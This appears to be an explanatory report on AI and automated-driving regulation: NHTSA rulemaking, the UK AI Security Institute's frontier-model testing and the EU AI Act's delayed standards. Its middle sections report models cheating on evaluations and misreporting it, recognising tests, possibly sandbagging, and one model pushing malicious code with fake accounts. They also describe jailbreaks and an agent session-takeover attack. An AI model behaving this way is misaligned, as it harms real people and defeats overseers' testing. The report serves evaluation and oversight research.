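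Confidence in the main claim also falls with each additional claim it depends on. If it needs all four narrower claims, and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Real claims are rarely independent, and few assessors would put such numbers on them, but the overall argument can still be doubtful even when each of the four sections is convincing.

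This approach suits a new technology because it can combine many kinds of evidence and does not require the regulator to foresee the design. Its main weakness is that the people who write the argument usually want to reach its conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. The contractor had left more than 40% of the hazards unresolved, and an independent adviser hired by the Ministry of Defence did not catch the problem either.

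Assessors of automated driving have less experience than aircraft engineers, and the new rules give them incomplete instructions. In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, pointing out that Regulation No. 185 contains requirements with no matching assessment and assessments with no matching requirement. Japan raised the harder problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model turns camera images into driving decisions. An assessor can see little of how such a model decides, may be unable to reproduce a failure, and may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed identifying the issues first and considering amendments later.

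Work on monitoring is more advanced. The European Commission looked for warning signs of a crash in recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the recordings were of human drivers, and an automated car might follow at a safe distance and still crash for reasons this measure does not detect.

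In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring clubs as well as motor sport, welcomed the regulations but did not regard them as definitive validation of the technology. Governments set up a series of workshops in October 2026 to compare how they apply the rules.

### The American search for an objective test

The United States voted for the UN text, but it has no force in American law until NHTSA adopts it through its own rulemaking, and the text fits that law badly. The 1966 Act requires standards to be stated in objective terms, and in *Chrysler* the court threw out a crash test because its dummy could produce different results in different laboratories. Two assessors could disagree far more about whether a safety case is convincing. The Act also defines a safety standard as a minimum standard of vehicle performance, so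 it is doubtful that NHTSA could use one to require a management system.

On 10 March 2026 NHTSA began a rulemaking to set performance requirements for automated driving. The agency plans to identify "behavioral competencies", the skills a car needs to drive safely, and to write a repeatable test for each. Morrison told Bloomberg, in the interview carried by Transport Topics, that the standards should be objective so that a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. He wants to finish the rulemaking before the presidential term ends in January 2029. NHTSA scheduled its first request for public comment for October 2026.

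The agency has relied heavily on technical discussions to get this far. In November 2025 it held a workshop with round tables on nine topics, including how to assess performance in the near term and what belongs in a safety case. At a second meeting, on the day the agency announced the rulemaking, Morrison questioned the heads of Aurora, Waymo and Zoox, and participants then spent the afternoon in working groups. Developers know which situations are difficult for their cars, and the agency needs that information to choose test scenarios. But developers also have an obvious interest in the agency choosing scenarios that their cars already handle.

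NHTSA is still researching tools for testing automated cars. NHTSA (2026), a report to Congress, describes tests that put virtual objects in front of a real car, which would let a tester stage a near-collision with a child without endangering anyone. Another project is an independent trip recorder that would log what was around the car, so the agency would not have to rely on data from the car's own sensors. The agency is also looking for an objective way to choose test scenarios.

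The more a test resembles real driving, the harder it is to meet the legal demand for repeatability. For example, NHTSA could test a car's behaviour at roadworks by specifying the position of every cone, the approach speed and the lighting, and require the car to stay in the marked lane. Any manufacturer could repeat that test and know whether its car passes. But a pass would be weak evidence of how the car handles a different layout, and a developer could tune the software to the published one, as Volkswagen did with the exhaust test. If NHTSA instead varied the layout at random, it would learn more about the car's general ability, but the manufacturer could no longer be certain beforehand that the car would pass.

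NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, complained of the opposite fault in a speech reported in Mobility Engineering's *WCX* (2026), saying that many existing standards lock manufacturers into "formulaic check-the-box approaches". He wants purer performance standards. These work for brakes, where stopping distance covers most of what matters. But in its recent proposal on brakes for cars without pedals, NHTSA expressly leaves open whether the car brakes at the right moment, which it treats as a separate question of driving performance.

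A safety case and a set of tests could complement each other, with the tests setting a minimum that a court could enforce and the safety case covering situations nobody had written a test for. The UN rules come close to this by letting authorities run tests to confirm a manufacturer's evidence. In the United States, only the tests are on course to become binding. NHTSA told the UN drafting group in October 2026 that it may cover safety cases and management systems in new voluntary guidance, on which it is taking comments until July 2027. The agency had already dropped a proposed voluntary programme for automated vehicles in June 2026, noting that few companies seemed likely to join and that safety groups thought it too weak.

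### Exemptions with adjustable terms

The closest thing NHTSA has to a licence is an exemption from its safety standards. A company needs one to put a car without a steering wheel or pedals on the road, because existing standards assume a human driver. NHTSA has a quick procedure for research and demonstrations, which it used for more than 460 imported automated vehicles between 2016 and 2025 and then opened to American-built ones. Zoox, which builds robotaxis without manual controls, received the first exemption for American-built vehicles under this procedure in August 2025. To charge for rides, a company needs a general exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year and usually requires NHTSA to find that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that meets the standards.

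Before June 2025, NHTSA seldom attached conditions to a general exemption, and when it did, it fixed them for the vehicle's whole life. Officials were slow to decide applications for automated cars because they had to anticipate what the software might do years later. Since then, the exemption has included a permanent condition that the company must follow an "operational authorization", a separate document that NHTSA can replace. The first authorization reflects what the system can do at the start, perhaps driving slowly in one district. As the system improves, the company can ask for wider permission, and NHTSA can change the terms if a safety problem appears.

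This lets the agency act before it has a test. It needs to decide only whether the next step is reasonable, and each step supplies evidence for the one after. The drawback is its heavy reliance on the agency's discretion. NHTSA describes the procedure but gives no measurable threshold for moving from one authorisation to the next. Simshauser acknowledged that companies investing this much should not have to depend on regulators' discretion. Zoox applied for a general exemption in September 2025 and was still waiting for a decision in mid-2026.

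Exemptions also apply only to vehicles that break an existing standard. Waymo's converted Jaguars have steering wheels and pedals, so they need no exemption, and NHTSA cannot use one to impose conditions on them. The agency will lose further leverage as it rewrites the old standards. It has already proposed changing the rules on gear displays, windscreen wipers and brakes for cars with no manual controls. If those changes take effect before the performance standard does, a company could sell a driverless car that meets every federal rule, with no federal limit on where or how it drives.

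## 2023 to 2026: governments begin testing frontier models

NHTSA can make companies report crashes and recall cars even where it has no driving standard. Governments that wanted to test frontier AI models in 2023 had no comparable law, so they asked the companies for access. The companies mostly agreed, on terms they could later change. The British government has since built some demanding tests, but nobody has yet given any of them a pass mark that a court could enforce.

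### Pledges and agreements

In June 2023, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models for research and safety work. A month later, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with outside experts. In November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, governments and companies agreed that states should help test the next generation of models. Around the same time, Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute. The American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency.

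These pledges did not specify which models the testers would get, in what form or for how long. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the British institute any access before release. In Seoul the following month, 16 companies signed more detailed commitments, including one to define the risks they would treat as intolerable. They promised only to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".

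The American institute got firmer terms in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements covering access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both institutes changed their names in 2025, the British one to the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). (By October 2026 AISI was referring to an American partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a newer name.)

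AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Officials wanted to be sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "because they're American companies". Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

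The companies regained permission after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. Although British law had not changed, AISI's access turned out to depend on the US government as well as on the companies, and that government was already taking more control. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which organisations could use the newest models, though a White House official said it did not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

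Anyone can download an open-weight model once its developer has published it, so testers don't need permission. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. But testers who rely on the public release can start only after the developer can no longer take the model back.

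### What the testers received

AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Four days is short for this kind of work, since a single run of the same cyber test would take nearly half that time at the previous model GPT-6 Astra's typical pace of 42.6 hours. The Financial Times had reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days for work that had taken months with GPT-4.

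OpenAI supplied the model with its cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard for cyber evaluations. Testing without safeguards measures what the model can do for someone who gets past them or steals the model. The public uses a more restricted product. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get a model to break its own rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To assess the danger to the public, a government needs to know both what a model can do without safeguards and how well the safeguards work. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI tested both the capabilities and the safeguards of the earlier GPT-5.5.

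Testers also want to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, because it can show why the model took a particular step. They do not always get full access to it. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* leaves GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of one analysis for this reason.

Models that companies use only internally are harder for governments to test, since AISI's arrangements centre on testing before release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers some unreleased models, but it is the company's own assessment. Without a law, the developer decides whether to submit a model, which version to send, how long the testers may keep it and what to do about their findings.

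### Finding and fixing flaws together

OpenAI's September 2025 account of its work with the two institutes describes how cooperation between testers and company engineers led to security fixes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser on the user's behalf. CAISI had early access to the product and used it to learn how the system worked. After the release, CAISI's engineers found two new security flaws. They first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but later found that an attacker could take over a user's session by combining the flaws with an attack on the model. The combined attack succeeded in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

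AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave AISI's testers access to unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, to versions with some protections turned off, and to the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others to retrain its filters or change how it enforced its rules.

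OpenAI used the government engineers' data to improve a product, whereas in the 1960s the regulator used data from carmakers' engineers to write requirements. Improving the product probably made people safer sooner than a rule would have, but it set no requirement for OpenAI's competitors or for OpenAI's next product.

Safeguards got stronger over this period. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. It is unclear how much of this came from the joint work, and the testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried.

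### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Evaluators start with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, how, and at which step an AI model would make the difference. In their biology trial, Hong and colleagues assumed a novice who needed help with laboratory work. For its hardest cyber test, Zero Energy, AISI assumed a model would act alone against a company with good security.

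The evaluators then need tasks that stand in for the threat. In many cyber tasks, the model must find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system. It can reach the flag only by finding and exploiting weaknesses, so success is evidence of the skill. A cyber range is a whole simulated network in which the model has to link many such steps together. AISI's earlier ranges contained a deliberately planted way in, but its Zero Energy range did not. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

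The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance. The evaluators write instructions, supply software tools, set a limit on time or computing cost and decide how many attempts to allow. The number of attempts alone can change the result. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

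A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Which figure an evaluator should report depends on the threat model. The 65% figure matters if an attacker can try repeatedly without being noticed. Evaluators use both conventions, sometimes in the same document. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber skills, gives an average success rate of 59% on one set of tasks and the number of challenges solved at least once, 20 out of 22, on another.

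A model may find the flag in an exercise by breaking the rules, so finding it is not enough to show that the model succeeded fairly. Every model that the AI Security Institute (AISI) checked for this kind of cheating attempted it some of the time. When asked, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI therefore has people read the records of its published evaluations, and in its cheating study it also used another AI model to search for violations. These checks are slow, and evaluators have little time when a developer is about to release a model.

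GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's cost $429. The models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

Finally, the evaluators compare the results with a threshold. Mathrubhumi describes OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had placed both Astra models above it, and AISI said that its results supported this rating. That was a judgement, because the threshold does not specify a score on Zero Energy or any other range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the simulated network had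 no security team to notice an intruder and that a setup error gave the models a head start, so someone also had to decide how much these differences from a real company mattered.

The company can also change the threshold. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists revisions to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Companies can have good reasons to revise a threshold they set before anyone understood the capability well, but regulated companies normally cannot change the limits they must meet.

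### Why the results are not yet objective tests

In the air bag case, Judge Peck required a compliance test to give identical results under identical conditions and to rely on instruments, not opinion. A flag meets the second requirement fairly well, because an evaluator does not need an opinion to tell whether the model found the right string. The difficulties are in the rest of the procedure.

A poor result may reflect poor elicitation. Tom Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 that techniques applied after training, such as better prompting and access to tools, often improved a model's performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy with AISI's set-up in the time allowed, but it might have succeeded with a better set-up. A success is much more informative because, unless the model cheated, it shows that the model can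 do the task. A rule against releasing dangerous models would rely heavily on failures, the less informative result, because it would clear models that failed to do dangerous tasks.

Tests also saturate, meaning that models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an earlier range from the AI Security Institute (AISI), according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI responded by building harder ranges, but the Astra models solved the hardest one the first time the institute tested them on it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", wrote AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete. Shorter tests saturate too. *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the Italian software company noze, notes that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version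 that OpenAI rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months.

A regulator could keep replacing the test, but it would then struggle to say what level of capability the law forbids. Difficulty ratings do not solve this, because models do not always score lower on challenges rated harder. In Irregular's results, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the "easy" challenges on real software and hardware, 15% of the "medium" ones and 17% of the "hard" ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of the medium challenges and 39% of the hard ones. Either there were too few challenges to separate the levels, or the tasks that are hard for people are not the ones that are hard for these models.

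Small sample sizes are a problem throughout the field. If a model succeeds in all 12 of 12 runs, testers can say with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 78% of the time under those conditions, which is strong evidence for most purposes. If it succeeds in three of ten, the result is compatible with any rate from about 7% to 65%. Many published scores don't include such a range. In a 2024 paper, Evan Miller of Anthropic argued that evaluations are experiments, but that the people designing them have mostly ignored the statistics experiments require. He found that on some popular tests, where questions come in related groups, the true margin of error could be more than three times what a simple calculation gives.

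The uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether a model has changed since the test. AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the earlier version finished the range in three of ten attempts and the later one in six. Two equally capable versions could show a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The later version had probably improved, because it also completed a simulated industrial control system range that no earlier model had passed. But with only ten runs per version, a regulator could easily miss a real improvement. Developers can also improve a system after release by giving it better tools, without altering the model, so a law would have to specify which changes require a new test.

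Publishing Zero Energy in full would present AISI with the same dilemma as publishing a roadworks layout for automated cars. Developers could check their models in advance, but the solution could end up in the next model's training data, and a pass would then show memory more than skill. The regulator would probably have to publish the type of test and the scoring rules but keep the actual network secret.

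### Models that recognise a test

Unlike cyber ranges, which test what a model can do, alignment evaluations test what it tends to do, such as whether it respects a limit when ignoring it would help it finish a task. These evaluations are much less useful if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when the institute ran alignment evaluations on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in one. AI models seem to learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the exhaust test.

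The 96% does not mean that suspicion made the model behave better. A model can consider the possibility and then act as it would have anyway, as Anthropic asks Claude to do in its guidance. But it is very hard to check whether the suspicion changed the model's behavior, because only about 20 of 500 runs would be free of it, and those 20 might differ from the rest in other ways.

Anthropic has tried to answer the question by examining the model's internal activity. By its measure, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how much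 to discount the good results. Anthropic had listed as a limitation in its August report that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

An accident occurred in July 2026 while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5. The institute had given the model a flag-finding challenge with internet access and no cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that no real-world harm resulted, but calls the incident serious.

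Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation to test whether the model acted as it did because it believed everything was simulated. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

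Newer models did better in these experiments. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether they did better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both had studied the incident closely, and a regulator applying a pass mark would have faced the same disagreement. When a model has recognised a test, bad conduct still counts against it, but good conduct is much harder to interpret.

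Capability tests are less exposed to this problem, because behaving well does not help a model break into a network. But a model could deliberately underperform. By December 2025, AISI had found that models could do this when instructed to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). A year later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people catch a model misbehaving were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

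### What the testers can vouch for

The capacity gap has narrowed most, at least in Britain. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has recruited strong technical staff despite paying less than private companies, and other governments' institutes use its free evaluation software, Inspect. The United States now has classified cyber tests as well.

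But a government can easily lose this capacity for a while. After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and did not resume most of its testing until about the beginning of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In the meantime, it restricted internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran and reassessed how it designed them. A government that wants to test dangerous models must also contain them, which takes more money and staff.

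Governments have wider access to frontier models than they did in 2023, but in Britain that access still has no legal backing. The gap in testing methods has narrowed for some cyber skills, where testers can check whether a model gets through a realistic network. It remains wide for biology, where a realistic trial takes months, and for alignment, where it may be growing because models can detect tests.

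The testers have never offered to certify that a model is safe. The paper that introduced the British institute in November 2023 said the institute would not designate any system "safe" and described its work as a secondary check. When the two institutes published their joint tests in 2024, they called the findings preliminary and pointed to their limited time and resources. AISI can say only that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in its published results, and it expects its detection methods to become less effective as models improve.

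AISI can vouch only that a particular version of a model, with particular tools and no safeguards, broke into a particular network in every completed run. This narrower finding is still useful, because it could support an order to strengthen security before release, if a law provided for one. AISI isn't asking for that power. In October 2026 it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements", and that it hoped to work with companies to develop best practice, which could later inform formal standards.

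## 2021 to 2026: the EU AI Act and its late standards

The European Union passed a law first, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute built its tests without one. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets broad requirements for risky AI systems and relies on technical standards for the detail, but nobody had written those standards when the Act passed. They were so late that in 2026 the EU postponed the duties that depended on them. The EU's code of practice for frontier models was ready much sooner. Since August 2026 the EU has also had the legal power to demand access to models.

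### How European product law uses standards

Until the mid-1980s, the European Community tried to harmonise product rules by writing technical specifications into its laws. Every member government had to agree, and negotiations over one product could drag on for ten years or more. In May 1985 the governments adopted what became known as the New Approach. A law now states only the "essential requirements", for example that a pressure vessel must be strong enough for its intended use, and private standards bodies work out the engineering. (The first law of this kind, in 1987, happened to cover simple pressure vessels, small relatives of the steam boiler.)

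The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests a standard from the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC. Their committees draft it, national standards organisations vote on it, and the Commission reviews the result. If the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*, it becomes a harmonised standard. Authorities then presume that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. A manufacturer may use another method but must then show that the method is good enough.

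A European harmonised standard is formally voluntary, unlike the private test method that the American brake rule makes compulsory by citing it. Most manufacturers follow the standard anyway, because proving compliance without it is expensive and the outcome is uncertain.

For most products, the manufacturer checks its own work and applies the CE mark. Riskier products must be checked by a notified body, an organisation (usually a private company) that a national government has judged competent and reported to the Commission. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which can be any suitable one in the EU. The body's certificate is valid in every member state.

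The best-known failure of this system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. PIP had approval to use a medical-grade silicone gel but filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial one. Its notified body, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff had time to hide the evidence. TÜV Rheinland never tested an implant or looked at the purchasing records. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

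A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that it was using the wrong silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice found that the law had not generally required notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to investigate further only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. But an assessor that makes only announced visits is unlikely to find such evidence.

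The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires unannounced audits at least once every five years and sets stricter conditions for the notified bodies that certify devices. The stricter conditions made these bodies more trustworthy but left too few qualified in time to recertify all the devices on the market. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline for older devices to 2027 or 2028.

### What the AI Act left to the standards

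The Commission proposed the same method for AI in 2021. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift, or if it is used for a listed sensitive purpose, including hiring, education, public benefits, law enforcement and border control.

The Act requires, for example, that people can effectively oversee software that ranks job applicants, and that its training data have "appropriate statistical properties". Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, expected standards to turn such phrases into steps a company can follow, for instance by listing which statistical properties are worth measuring in each context. The developer could then follow the steps, document the results and declare the software compliant.

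For most of the sensitive purposes, the developer makes that declaration alone, much as an American carmaker does. Developers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, need a notified body unless they apply harmonised standards in full. Without standards, they cannot assess their own systems, and governments were also late in setting up the arrangements for appointing notified bodies.

### Two missed deadlines

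The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the two bodies missed the first deadline, April 2025, and then the August 2025 deadline that the Commission set in June.

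The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, appeared in October 2026. The Commission announced it on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. EN 18286 covers quality management, or how a company organises and documents its work, so it does not specify how accurate or fair a system must be. The other standards were still in development.

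The standards were late partly because the committees had little to copy. In 1967, American regulators could adopt tests that engineers had used on car parts for years. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, the Commission's research centre assessed eight promising AI standards and rated the maturity and detail of all eight as middling or poor. The main international standard on safety-critical software recommends against using AI in such systems because engineers cannot verify the AI's components one by one.

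The Commission also wants harmonised standards to be "objectively verifiable". Pouget and Zuhdi cite the Commission's specification for medical tests that diagnose HIV or Covid-19 as a model of the precision it has in mind. It specifies the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts should carry them out, what they must record and what score the product must reach. A committee can write this for a blood test because each sample has a correct answer, but it is much less clear what the correct ranking of job applicants would be.

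Standards for protecting fundamental rights were even harder to write. In an ordinary risk assessment, the manufacturer rates each hazard by its severity and likelihood, then looks up the combination in a grid to see whether the risk is tolerable. Engineers know how to grade an injury, but they have no such scale for discrimination or loss of privacy, and the EU's Charter lists fifty rights. Standards committees felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority to set thresholds for these. Consumer and digital-rights groups agreed, arguing that such decisions belonged in the democratic process. Pouget and Zuhdi suggested that the Commission set the thresholds itself, for example by deciding that a consistent 20% gap in scores between men and women in a job-evaluation system calls for further investigation.

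Some of the Act's requirements may also conflict. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* gives the example of a system whose most accurate and robust version is one that people cannot effectively oversee. The Act requires both accuracy and oversight, and it left the committees to decide how much of one a developer may give up for the other.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. Small groups of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its first vote could go to publication without the usual second vote. *The EU’s Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) gives late 2026 as the target for publication.

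### The Digital Omnibus

A month later the Commission proposed to postpone the duties. Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member governments, on 29 June. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. According to its preamble, delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities and checking arrangements made compliance costlier than expected.

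| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
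| High-risk systems for sensitive purposes | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's original proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have applied the high-risk duties six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that enough standards or guidance were ready, and no later than the dates now in the law. Parliament and the Council kept only the fixed dates. This was probably the better choice, because a start date that depended on the standards would have given any company with a seat on a standards committee a reason to draft slowly.

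The fixed dates also give developers a reason to launch high-risk systems early and keep changes small. A company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027, for example, could escape the rules that begin in December. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design doesn't change. Developers update software often, so the exemption may not last long in practice.

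Unlike EPA's postponements in the 1970s, the Omnibus sets no interim requirements for high-risk systems, although older laws on discrimination, data protection and product safety still apply to them. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing, like the one for HIV tests, but by mid-2026 those were late too.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. Someone who wanted stricter rules could make much the same complaint about the changes, since the new dates don't settle what error rate is acceptable.

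### A code for general-purpose models

The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers of such models must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", reduce the risks they find, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. But hardly any protocols for testing frontier models are standardised.

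By October 2026, the Commission had not asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for general-purpose models. Its AI Office, the department that oversees these models, organised the drafting of a code of practice instead. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments joined when drafting opened in September 2024. Independent experts, including the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups, wrote the text and revised it after each round of comments. They published the final version on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

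The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. The developer first writes a framework that describes how it will assess risks and what level of risk it will accept. For each new model it must then consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people.

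The evaluations must bring out what the model can do. Testers should get as much out of it as a realistic misuser could, where appropriate by using a version with few or no safeguards. They also need enough computing power, engineering help and time. The code suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, though under its own agreement with OpenAI and not under the code.

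The developer must test the model and also bring in qualified independent evaluators. It can skip the independent evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception could matter a good deal because, according to Christoph, there are few qualified evaluators and their methods are not yet comparable from one evaluation to the next. Scarce evaluators may also find it easier to insist on proper access, although the developer still chooses and pays them, as PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland.

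The developer then decides under its own framework whether the risk is acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release. If a serious incident occurs after release, the developer must make a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

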